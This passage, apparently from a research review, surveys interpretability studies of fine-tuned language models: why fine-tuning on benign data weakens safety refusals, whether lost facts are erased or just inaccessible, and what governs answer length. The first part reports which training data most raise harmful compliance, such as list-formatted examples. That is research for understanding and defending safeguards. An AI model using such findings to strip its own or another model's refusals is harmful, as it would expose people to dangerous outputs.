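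The ranking worked much better when it also compared each example with refusals of the same harmful requests. Training on the top 100 examples then led to 67% harmful answers, compared with 13% for random examples and 4% for the bottom 100. Guo and colleagues' low-conflict examples may therefore have conflicted with safety after all. The improved ranking is still imperfect. On Dolly, the bottom 100 led to 18% harmful answers, compared with 8% for random examples.

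Other researchers have measured conflict between the task and safety gradients during training. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the two had a negative inner product in a large fraction of steps, but even unrelated gradients would have one about half the time. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a consistently negative relation, which is stronger evidence of conflict. However, a quarter of the training examples in that test were harmful, so the result may not apply to harmless data.

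Even a complete absence of conflict at the start might not protect refusal. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse training as a smooth path through the space of possible weights. If $g$ is now the gradient of the task loss at the original weights $\theta^*$, then after a short training time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

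Fine-tuning initially moves the weights in a straight line, but the path bends because the gradient changes as the weights change. Suppose refusal depends on a few sharp directions, in which small weight changes do a lot of damage. Suppose also that the straight line avoids these directions but the bend points into them. Movement into them then grows at least in proportion to $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least in proportion to $t^4$. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply this lower bound by 16.

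It is uncertain whether real models meet these conditions. Measuring the bend would have taken too much computation, so Springer and colleagues tested a simpler score, which measures how much of the total weight change lies along the sharp directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly distinguished datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm. It did not predict the damage with LoRA, the method Cao and colleagues used to train most of their models.

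He and colleagues took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for example by adding "1." at the start. This raised the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 13% to 56%. The rewriting changed mainly the format, so the format must have caused most of the increase. He and colleagues suggest that such examples teach the model to begin with something other than a refusal. That would fit the disrupted-step explanation and the numbered bank robbery plan. The result is also compatible with gradient conflict, because the gradients of list examples were slightly more similar to those of harmful data than the gradients of random examples were.

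### Refusal loses to a competing answer

Guo and colleagues next used the logit lens to track refusal through Llama's layers at the position where the answer begins. For each layer, they calculated a refusal margin by taking the highest logit in a chosen set of tokens that suggest refusal and subtracting the highest logit in a chosen set that suggest compliance. A positive margin favours refusal.

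In the aligned model, the refusal logit rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance logit near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal logit still rose, but the compliance logit rose earlier and further, so the refusal logit stayed below it. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a competing response rather than removed the refusal signal.

They then copied the aligned model's residual stream into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. For each layer, they measured what fraction of the gap between the two models' final refusal margins the patch closed.

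The effect grew with depth, and patching after the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned margin. Guo and colleagues describe this as a test of sufficiency. To test necessity, they put the fine-tuned model's states into the aligned model. Patching after the last layer made the aligned model's refusal margin negative. They conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change.

Patching the state after the last layer would restore nearly all of the margin wherever in the model the change had happened, so the result doesn't locate the change. That state already reflects the computation of every earlier layer, and only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain before the logits. Copying it therefore copies almost the entire answer. Lee and colleagues use a last-layer patch as the upper bound when they compare other patches. In their experiments on Llama, after fine-tuning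 on harmful data, patches from about the middle of the network already restored refusals.

The weaker effect of Guo and colleagues' patches in earlier layers is more informative. When a patch at some layer fails to restore refusal, something after that layer must be counteracting it. This could be the later layers' changed weights or information from other token positions, since the patch replaced the state at only one position and later attention heads can still use the states at the others. Transplanting only the last layer's weights would better test whether that layer is responsible.

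Refusal returns quickly with safety training, which is further evidence that fine-tuning leaves harm recognition in place. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Ten examples are probably too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) offers a reason so few can be enough. Different refusal examples push the weights in almost the same direction, so the gradient from one closely approximates the gradient from a whole batch.

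Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful compliance without any further training, from 86% to 35% in one Llama version and from 60% to 2% in another. But an answer that begins with an apology will often continue as a refusal whatever the question was. The ten examples could likewise have taught the model to refuse more requests of every kind. Guo and colleagues checked the retrained models' scores on knowledge and reading tests, but a model can do well on those and still refuse harmless questions. Measuring how often the models refused harmless requests before and after recovery would show whether they were again distinguishing these from harmful ones.

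### What the two studies establish about causes

Cao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues agree that fine-tuning does not erase the information that a refusal needs, and that something is different at the position where the answer begins. They disagree about how deep in the network the main change occurs. Guo and colleagues place it in the last layer, while Cao and colleagues found that the models with weakened refusal diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. In five of the eight models, the loss was visible by the halfway point. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement, since Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights with five passes over 100 examples and Cao and colleagues mostly used LoRA with 1,600 examples. But the disagreement may come mainly from the last-layer patch, which would have given a figure close to 100% wherever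 in the network the change began.

The patching experiments support the claim that the state at the start of the answer drives refusal or compliance in these models. Guo and colleagues swapped states between the models in both directions, so the experiments also show that the difference between those states is enough to account for the change in the first token. The experiments don't show which component's change produced that difference. The sharpness measurements point to the late MLPs, but the researchers did not restore those MLPs' old weights to see whether refusal returned.

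Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same original model on different datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. Llama versions trained on Alpaca retained 0.27–0.29 of the harm separation at the template's last token and answered 34–59% of harmful requests, while versions trained on GSM8K retained 0.94–1.02 and answered 0.3%. The choice of dataset therefore caused both differences. The measurements don't establish whether the data weakened refusal through the change in the template state that the probe detects. Researchers could test this by shifting the fine-tuned model's states at the template's last token back along the probe's direction, just enough to restore the original scores, and counting how many refusals return.

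## When a fine-tuned model gets facts wrong, has it lost them?

Models with weakened refusal can usually still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Similarly, a fine-tuned model that names the wrong capital may still have the right one stored in its weights. The reason for the error depends on which step of recall has failed.

### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each that the models completed correctly. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and "Apple" is the answer. Recall took three steps:

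1. Early MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream at the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to pick the answer out of the subject's state and copy it to the last position.

Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time, to find out when information moves. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens lowered the probability by 35–45%, but in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the information about the subject does.

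For the first step, they applied the logit lens to the state at the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the later layers, nearly half did. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". When they did the same with the average of the subject's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, the share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. The layers therefore add most of this information. When they set component outputs to zero, they found that the early MLPs are its main source.

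Not every fact follows this route. Geva and colleagues saw attention heads extract the answer in about 70% of predictions. The route also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLPs have the strongest causal effects in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but early attention layers do in models based on Qwen. Many experiments on forgotten facts use the Qwen family.

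### Three kinds of wrong answer

A fine-tuned model can be marked wrong because it has lost a fact, because it fails to recall one it still stores, or because it gives the right answer in a form that the scorer rejects. For instance, exact-match scoring gives no credit for "Paris, which has been the seat of government for centuries" when the reference answer is "Paris".

Asking for a fact in different ways can help show whether a model has lost it or just can't recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested whether models had stored facts by priming them with the original Wikipedia passage, and also let them reason before answering. In models built for reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Questions that reversed the order of the original text were harder when models had to produce the answer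 themselves (GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts this way, against 83% in the original order), but no harder as multiple-choice questions. A model's failure to produce a fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing. However, the experiment tested finished models without comparing them with earlier versions, so it did not show how fine-tuning had changed them.

### Do facts stay in the same place?

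Du and colleagues did compare versions. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on their true and false statements, paired so that only the subject differs (Paris or Seattle, for example). They patched single states from the true statement into the run on the false one and recorded

$$M = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

for every layer and token position. A high value means that the state copied there carries information that makes the statement come out true. Averaging over all pairs gives a map of where the model handles this kind of fact. The high values lay at the subject, the object and the last token.

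The base and post-trained maps were almost identical in all but one case. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version ranged from 0.981 to 0.998, and correlations for the SFT version were similar. In the Mistral-7B family, correlations were above 0.96 except for one of −0.08, where the SFT model labelled most false statements TRUE before any patching, so the method had nothing to detect.

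Models with matching maps can still differ in what they know, partly because of how Du and colleagues scaled the maps. They divided the range of values in each map into 20 equal bins, set the lower ten to zero and gave the upper ten the values 0.1 to 1. Suppose patching at five places has effects of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 in the base model and 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 after fine-tuning. Every effect has halved, but both maps become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a correlation of 1. Averaging over statements could also hide the loss of a few facts among hundreds. The task also supplies both the city and the country, so it tests whether the model recognises a fact, and a model can recognise facts that it can no longer recall. The result shows that post-training left the places where these models handle such statements largely unchanged, but it provides little evidence about the facts that a model gets wrong.

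States patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, while states patched in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. But inserting a base state only tests whether the later layers can still use it, which they might do even if the early layers had stopped producing it.

Du and colleagues found that truth directions from the Llama base model also worked in its SFT and Instruct versions. They fitted probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. Probes from the base model classified the states of the SFT and Instruct models with 78–99% accuracy, within 4 percentage points of probes fitted on those models. The researchers also used the directions to steer the models' verdicts. The base direction and the model's own direction achieved nearly the same share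 of the possible change in the verdict, differing by at most 0.04. On statements about cities, for example, the base direction achieved 0.90 in the Instruct model and the model's own direction achieved 0.88. So post-training preserved the way these models represent whether a statement in front of them is true. These tests don't show whether the models can produce the missing word of such a statement.

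Post-training also tends to change how confident a model is, which affects how often it asserts a wrong fact. One candidate cause is entropy neurons, units in the last MLP with large output weights that hardly favour any token over another. They act through the final normalisation, which rescales all the logits, so they make the model more or less certain without changing its first choice. To find them, Du and colleagues took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights $w$ and selected the ten with the lowest

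$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{W_U w}{\lVert W_U\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and its norm is taken row by row. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so a change in these neurons doesn't explain the change in confidence. The comparison covers only their output weights, however. The same neurons could still fire more or less strongly because their inputs have changed.

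### What learning unknown facts does to known ones

An experiment on forgetting needs facts that the model definitely knew before fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked the original model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They kept only the facts it consistently got right or never got right. They then trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, all true, and measured forgetting on a separate set of known facts left out of training.

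In the first one or two epochs (passes through the training data), the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As the model then learned the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. In a control run on the known facts alone, it stayed stable. Further runs trained only one kind of component and froze the rest:

| What was trained | Unknown facts learned | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
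|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 95% | 99% | 78% |
| MLPs only | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Attention only | 1% | 95% | 93% |
| All weights, known facts only | none given | 100% | 96% |

The control is evidence that including the unknown facts in training caused the loss of accuracy. It also had half as many training examples, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy fell only once the model began to learn the unknown facts. The control doesn't show which part of the model is responsible. The second row shows that changes to the MLP weights are enough to cause the whole loss, but the MLPs contain most of the model's weights, so this narrows the location only a little. In the third row, training attention alone did little harm, but the model also learned almost none of the unknown facts, so the run can't show whether attention could learn them harmlessly.

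In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary instruction data have a similar effect. They split the answers in a public instruction dataset into individual claims and tested which ones Qwen3-4B-Base could already recall. They built three versions of the training set, in which the model already knew all, half or none of the factual claims. The prompts and the number of refusals were the same in each version. When asked for short biographies of 500 people, the model trained only on known factual claims got 52% of its claims right, compared with 39–40% for the other two. It also declined 214 requests, while the others declined 13 and 4.

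This again links training data to wrong answers, although the versions with fewer known claims also had shorter answers, averaging 13 or 14 claims instead of 17. But the experiment doesn't show that the model forgot anything. Many of the people were obscure, and a model that has learned to assert things it doesn't know will make more false claims about them even if it still has every old fact.

### Interference between similar names

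Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for the loss of held-out facts. One is that the model learns to guess in this way. Another is limited capacity, where new facts displace old ones for lack of room. The third is interference, where new facts disturb old ones that have similar internal representations. They taught the model invented places, each paired with a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones ("Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

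The model completely learned both the new facts with name-like places and those with random identifiers. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak, but with random identifiers it never fell more than 4 points at any scale. If the main cause were the number of new facts or the practice of answering unknown questions, both kinds should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

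To test whether the degree of similarity matters, the researchers replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how close each kind of name was to real cities in the original model's last layer, then trained on 10,000 places of each kind.

| Kind of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
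| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a key vector $k_x$, each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$, and the memory is a sum of products of the two. With $f(x)$ for the stored answer,

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x,$$

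where $s_y(x)$ is the logit of answer $y$ for subject $x$. A training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the logits of an old subject $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\, u_y^\top (u_a - \bar u)\; k_j^\top k_h,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. A new fact therefore disturbs an old one in proportion to how similar their subjects look to the model.

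Suppose that Italy leads Greece by 2 logits for Milan, and that every training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece relative to Italy by the same 0.5 logits for a subject with Bergadena's key. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, each step cuts Italy's lead for Milan by 0.35, and Greece overtakes Italy on the sixth step. If the overlap is 0.1, each step cuts the lead by 0.05, and Italy is still ahead after 39 steps.

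With many new facts, the pushes go towards different countries and partly cancel. In the model, their combined size grows with the square root of $S = M\overline{\rho^2}$, where $M$ is the number of new facts and $\overline{\rho^2}$ is their mean squared overlap with the old subject. This formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly but can give the wrong order when the number of facts also varies. With the cosines from the table, $\sqrt{S}$ is about 450 for a million random identifiers and 71 for 10,000 name-like places, so the identifiers should do more damage, but they did less. Much of the similarity may be common to all of the language model's states and have no effect on particular facts, in which case the raw cosine overstates the overlap. Kaplan and colleagues present the model as qualitative, and the experiments support interference better than they support this formula for it.

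The internal measurements also fit this explanation. Kaplan and colleagues measured drift in layer 14 as one minus the cosine similarity between the state at each held-out subject's last token and its original state. Drift rose to about 5% while the model learned the format. It then stayed there when the new places had random identifiers, but rose to about 11% when they had name-like ones. The researchers did not test whether restoring the original states brought the answers back, so the drift may accompany the forgetting without causing it.

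### Less attention to the name in the question

In the standard account of recall, a question about Milan also requires attention heads to read the state at "Milan". In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this later step, mostly in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major subject. They made 2,000 of these people known to the model by continuing its pretraining on their biographies. They used questions about half of the known people for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing.

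When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as majors, were about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell by more than half. Accuracy on other attributes and real-world facts also fell, but by less. Dang and colleagues then measured the model's attention to the person's name as it produced the first token of the fact, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. As the share of unknown people rose, attention to the name and accuracy both fell.

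Correlated declines don't show that one caused the other. Attention to the name depends partly on the state there, so fine-tuning could reduce that attention by altering the state. Kaplan and colleagues found drift in the same base model at layer 14, which is within the range that Dang and colleagues measured, so the two findings may reflect a single change.

Dang and colleagues also repeated the training with a penalty that kept the output of every attention layer close to its original value. Accuracy recovered substantially on the affected attribute and on real-world facts, but on the real-world facts, attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty. They attribute this to the penalty also blocking the increase in attention to names that training on known facts normally produces. When they applied the penalty to a model trained only on known people, attention to names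 fell by 9% and accuracy by 4%.

That may well be right, but then accuracy on real-world facts improved without any recovery in the quantity that was supposed to explain it. The penalty restricted changes in attention outputs generally, so the result is evidence that changes in attention play a role, but not that reduced attention to names does specifically. A penalty this strong may also have slowed the model's learning of the new facts, which alone would limit the damage.

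The experiments also showed that the wording of a question affects how far the damage spreads. Dang and colleagues trained on one reasoning task with unknown people and tested variants of it. Performance fell 17 points on a variant with similar wording but a different meaning, and only 7 points on one with the same meaning in different words. This suggests that shared wording could also help explain Kaplan and colleagues' results, which they attribute to semantic overlap. To the model, "Bergadena" may resemble a real city in meaning, but it also shares tokens with real names. Replacing those tokens with pieces of identifiers reduced both kinds of similarity.

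### Sorting lost facts from inaccessible ones

In other cases, much of the apparent forgetting comes from how answers are scored. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Knowing but Not Saying*, 2026) fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA on four-choice medical exam questions. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, fell from 65% to 44%, while its score on the non-medical part of the MMLU exam rose slightly. Since the two benchmarks cover different facts, the researchers also tested the same trivia facts as both free-answer and multiple-choice questions. Free-answer accuracy fell again, by about 19 points, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

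They then read the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 questions that it had got wrong and the base model had got right. Of these answers, 77% were too long or in the wrong format. One typical answer began correctly but continued into an explanation like those in the medical training data. With four worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly. It may have lost the facts needed for the remaining 30 or so, though a different prompt might still produce correct answers to some of them.

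The stable multiple-choice scores are weaker evidence than the recovered answers that the model kept the facts. A model can sometimes choose correctly from four options with only a vague association. The training also consisted of four-choice questions, so practice with the format could have offset some loss of knowledge. The worked examples don't have this problem, because they contained none of the answers.

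Poor formatting can't explain the losses that Kaplan and colleagues found. Their held-out questions had the same format as the training questions, and the control model learned that format without losing accuracy.

Retrieval can fail even when the format is simple. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using invented countries and capitals. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, one copy learned 1,000 facts as plain statements and the other learned the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second, both copies had identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy could then produce the new capitals.

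| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Neither stage had used the last two prompts. Both copies learned the new facts equally well as statements, so missing facts can't explain the first copy's failure. Training it four times as long on the statements made no difference to the last prompt. First-stage training on currencies instead of capitals helped nearly as much as the five forms, so the first stage taught a transferable way of retrieving facts in general.

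Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the model's internal state just before the answer. In the first copy, they ran the prompt "- Capital of X:" and replaced this state in one layer with the state from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Using a state from a prompt about a different country still raised accuracy to 95%, so the gain did not come simply from copying the answer.

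While the model was learning the new facts, they also shifted this state towards the one that another form of prompt produces. They did not shift it at test time. Accuracy on the prompt "The capital of X:" was 94%, compared with 2% after normal training and 10% after a random shift. This is unusually direct evidence that an internal state during training affects how the model can use a fact afterwards.

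The failures are extreme partly because the model is small and its training was very uniform. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered the last prompt 60% of the time before any intervention. In the much larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested, rephrasing a question had no significant effect, although reversing it did. The experiment also concerns new facts that a model never learned to retrieve in some forms, whereas Kaplan and colleagues studied facts that the model could retrieve before fine-tuning but not afterward.

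### Interference or failed access?

Interference and failed access can both apply to the same fact. Interference describes how training does damage, and failed access describes the state of the fact afterwards. In Kaplan and colleagues' memory model, the term that links Milan to Italy is still in the sum after the model has learned about Bergadena. The answer changes only because Greece now has a higher logit. On this account, weakening the competing answer should bring the correct one back. Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may disrupt recall without erasing knowledge, but their experiments measure only whether the model answers correctly.

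Two other results suggest that many of these facts survive. *MoRFI* (2026) fine-tunes models on data with different shares of unknown facts and uses sparse autoencoders to find features that change with that share. Steering with those features made the models answer some questions correctly again, and a model fine-tuned only on known facts could also produce 72–87% of the recovered facts. Adjusting a feature can't supply a different correct answer to each question, so the answers must have come from the weights. Suppressing features mostly worked better than amplifying them, as one would expect if fine-tuning had added something that interferes with recall.

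Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a model first on unknown people and then on known people, who made up 20% of the data. Accuracy on the test people was close to that of a model trained only on known people, and clearly higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. The test people were in neither part of the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have relearned their facts in the last stage. It must have kept those facts through the training on unknown people.

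Interference is the better of the two explanations for which facts a model gets wrong after learning new ones, because the damage depends strongly on how similar the names are. It is a weaker explanation for another result from Dang and colleagues, who found that, for a given share of unknown people, the damage was much worse if the training set contained no known people for the same attribute. Rehearsing known facts might protect similar ones from interference, but the model may also have learned to answer questions of this kind with a plausible guess.

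Researchers can show that a fine-tuned model still has a fact by finding a prompt or an intervention that brings back the right answer. It is harder to show that fine-tuning has erased a fact completely, because if every attempt fails, the fact may be gone or the researchers may not have found a way to retrieve it.

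## What decides how long a fine-tuned model's answers are?

A refusal or a recalled fact usually depends on a few tokens, but a model can end its answer at any position. If it gives the end token probability $p_t$ at position $t$, the chance that the answer is exactly $T$ tokens long, counting the end token, is

$$P(T) = p_T \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} (1 - p_t).$$

*Large Language Models* (2026) treats the end token as one entry in the vocabulary, so fine-tuning can raise or lower its logit just as it can for "Sorry" or "Paris".

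Suppose the probability of stopping is 0.01 at every position, so the average answer is 1/0.01 = 100 tokens long. The odds of stopping are then 1 to 99. Lowering the log-odds (the natural logarithm of that ratio) by 0.7 roughly halves the odds, to 1 to 199. The probability of stopping at each position falls by only half a percentage point, to 0.005, but the average answer grows to about 200 tokens.

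In a real answer, the end token is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence and much more likely after a full stop. If every sentence has 20 tokens and the answer ends after each one with probability 0.2, the average answer is five sentences, or 100 tokens, long. The same shift of 0.7 lowers that probability to 0.11 and lengthens the average answer to nine sentences.

### Stopping later or having more to say

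An answer can also grow without any change in the end token's logit. Suppose a model names three causes of the First World War and stops. One fine-tuned version names the same three and adds a summary, which requires the end token to have become less likely at the point where the original stopped. Another writes a paragraph on each cause and stops after the last one, which doesn't require that change. Researchers could tell these cases apart by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same finished answers and comparing the end token's log-odds after each sentence.

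*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes an experiment in which stopping depended closely on content. A vision-language model listed the matching panels of a picture by letter, writing either a comma or the end-of-turn token after each one. When the researchers blocked one group of attention heads from attending to the text at the last letter, the model continued 69% of the lists it should have finished. Blocking random heads never had this effect. On questions with a single answer, the model ended its turn every time, whichever attention they blocked. The heads therefore seem to help the model stop when a list is complete, but they aren't a general mechanism for stopping.

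Extra length often adds little of substance. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many answers to the same maths problems from each of 25 models. They paired answers that a language model judged to follow the same plan, with the longer answer having at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter. In 13 reasoning models from various developers, the longer answers were no more accurate (a difference of −0.5 points). In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate, and those that did better more often contained checks of the result. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference in any family.

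Without the pairing, longer answers looked worse because models write more on hard problems and also get more of them wrong. A rise in average length after fine-tuning is ambiguous for the same reason, since the model may be padding its answers, checking its work or struggling more often.

### What the training answers teach

As well as teaching a model when to stop, SFT teaches it when not to, because making the correct next word more likely makes every other token less likely, including the end token. In the simple case of one constant probability $p$ and $N$ training answers with lengths $T_1, \dots, T_N$, the part of the loss that concerns stopping is

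$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\log p + (T_i - 1)\log(1-p)\big].$$

The loss is smallest when the probability of stopping at each token is $p = N / \sum_i T_i$, or one divided by the average length of the training answers. In this simple case, shortening the answers of Shi and colleagues' biomedical models from their usual 340 tokens to the training answers' 30 would take a rise of $\log(339/29)$, or about 2.5, in the log-odds of stopping.

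How a developer averages the loss also affects answer length. If they divide each answer's loss by its length, as Shi and colleagues did, the best $p$ is the average of $1/T_i$, which gives short answers more influence. With one training answer of 10 tokens and one of 190, summing the losses leads to an average length of 100 tokens, while dividing by length first leads to 19. Real models can learn which prompts call for long answers, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

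In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. On 1,030 new instructions, it wrote longer answers than models trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples or on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 had rated highest. They also trained a model on LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,000 examples with answers more than twice as long as the longest ones in Alpaca. Its answers were about as long as those of the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers, so models don't just reproduce the average length of their training answers. LIMA draws most of its questions from internet forums, and the model may have learned to write at length only for questions like those. The datasets also differ in topic and style, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

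In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) report that adding long reasoning traces to the SFT data for Mistral's small open chat models raised scores on science and maths tests, but the answers then contained a lot of reflection, internal monologue and backtracking. Plain SFT on a mixture of short and long reasoning also made their 3-billion-parameter reasoning model verbose and repetitive, and some of its outputs never ended. Training this model to match the output probabilities of a larger reasoning model made it less verbose. The chat models seem to have learned to write more content, while the reasoning model's endless outputs look more like a failure to stop, although a model that keeps repeating itself may also never reach a point where stopping is likely.

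Stating the desired length in the training prompts doesn't necessarily help. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, fine-tuned four chat models on 8,732 examples that each asked for an exact number of words, from 10 to 4,000. The models got better at matching the requested length on long pieces but worse on short ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average error on short tasks rose from 13 words to 54. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the long answers dominated the loss, as in the calculation above when the loss is a plain sum over tokens.

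These experiments support the claim that training data change length. None of them identifies a component that carries the change.

### Predicting length before the answer begins

The length of an answer can be partly predicted from the model's state before it writes anything. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They joined the residual-stream vectors from all layers at the last token of each prompt and trained the probe to predict the answer's length in tokens. Cao and colleagues' control probe measured the length of the request instead.

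The baseline for the probe was a constant guess of each dataset's median length. On natural-language datasets, the probe's average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. When the prompt asked the model to count down from a given number, which fixes the length, Llama-3.1-8B's error fell from 150 tokens to 5.

For Llama on the maths problems in GSM8K, they also measured how much a simpler method could predict and how much the length varied by chance:

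| Prediction of answer length | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Same guess for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Prompt length and word frequencies | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on internal states | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

Surface features of the prompt recovered half of the probe's improvement, 8.2 tokens out of 16.4. The rest must come from something less superficial. That could be an estimate of length, but a state that represents a problem's difficulty or the number of steps it needs would also predict a long answer. The last row gives a rough limit on how accurately any method can predict length from the prompt alone, since the program picks tokens partly at random.

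Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe to predict the number of tokens remaining at every position in the answer. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, it was clearly more accurate than counting down from the first estimate, so the states also carry information that emerges during writing. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often precedes a correction, and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without the word. The model may have represented the extra work ahead, or the probe may have learned that "Wait" tends to come early in long answers.

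Probes trained on one dataset often failed on others. Those trained on natural language beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 transfers, while those trained on counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. The researchers also left out every answer that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, which removed about a third of Llama's answers on one set of long reasoning problems, so the results don't apply to the kind of endless output that Mistral's developers saw.

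### Steering answers to be shorter or longer

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects length by adding it to Llama's residual stream at layer 24 while the model solved GSM8K problems. Answers averaged 227 tokens without steering, 155 with the strongest push they used towards short answers, and 283 with the strongest push towards long ones.

These changes are modest. If the end token had the same probability at every token, raising its log-odds by 0.4 would shorten the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and lowering them by 0.2 would lengthen it to 283. Many directions might shift the end token's logit that much as a side effect. Merzouk and colleagues did not steer with random directions, so they cannot rule this out. They chose the layer and range after trying three layers, and the other two behaved erratically. At layer 8, moderate steering towards longer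 answers shortened them, while at layer 16 the same steering made 67% of answers reach the token limit.

They also did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct. The steered text remained fairly probable under the unsteered model, but a fluent solution can still skip a necessary step. They did not test whether the model uses the length estimate without steering either, which would require removing or patching the direction's activity during ordinary writing.

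A direction for conciseness has a larger effect. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed a difference-in-means direction from prompts with and without an instruction such as "The answer should be brief". Adding this direction to the activations of Phi-3, a small chat model from Microsoft, shortened answers to prompts that did not mention length. When they asked for a film plot involving dreams, a fist fight and a superpower, the model wrote 324 words without steering, 81 with a moderate weight and 23 with a large one. The 23-word plot was complete and included all three elements. Raising the end token's logit alone would more likely have cut the long plot off partway, so the direction must also have changed what the model wrote.

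Stolfo and colleagues then took a conciseness vector from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and added it to the base model. As they increased the vector's weight, the base model's answers became shorter. The base model's later layers could therefore respond to this vector before instruction tuning. This doesn't show that the base model produces the vector itself when someone asks for a brief answer.

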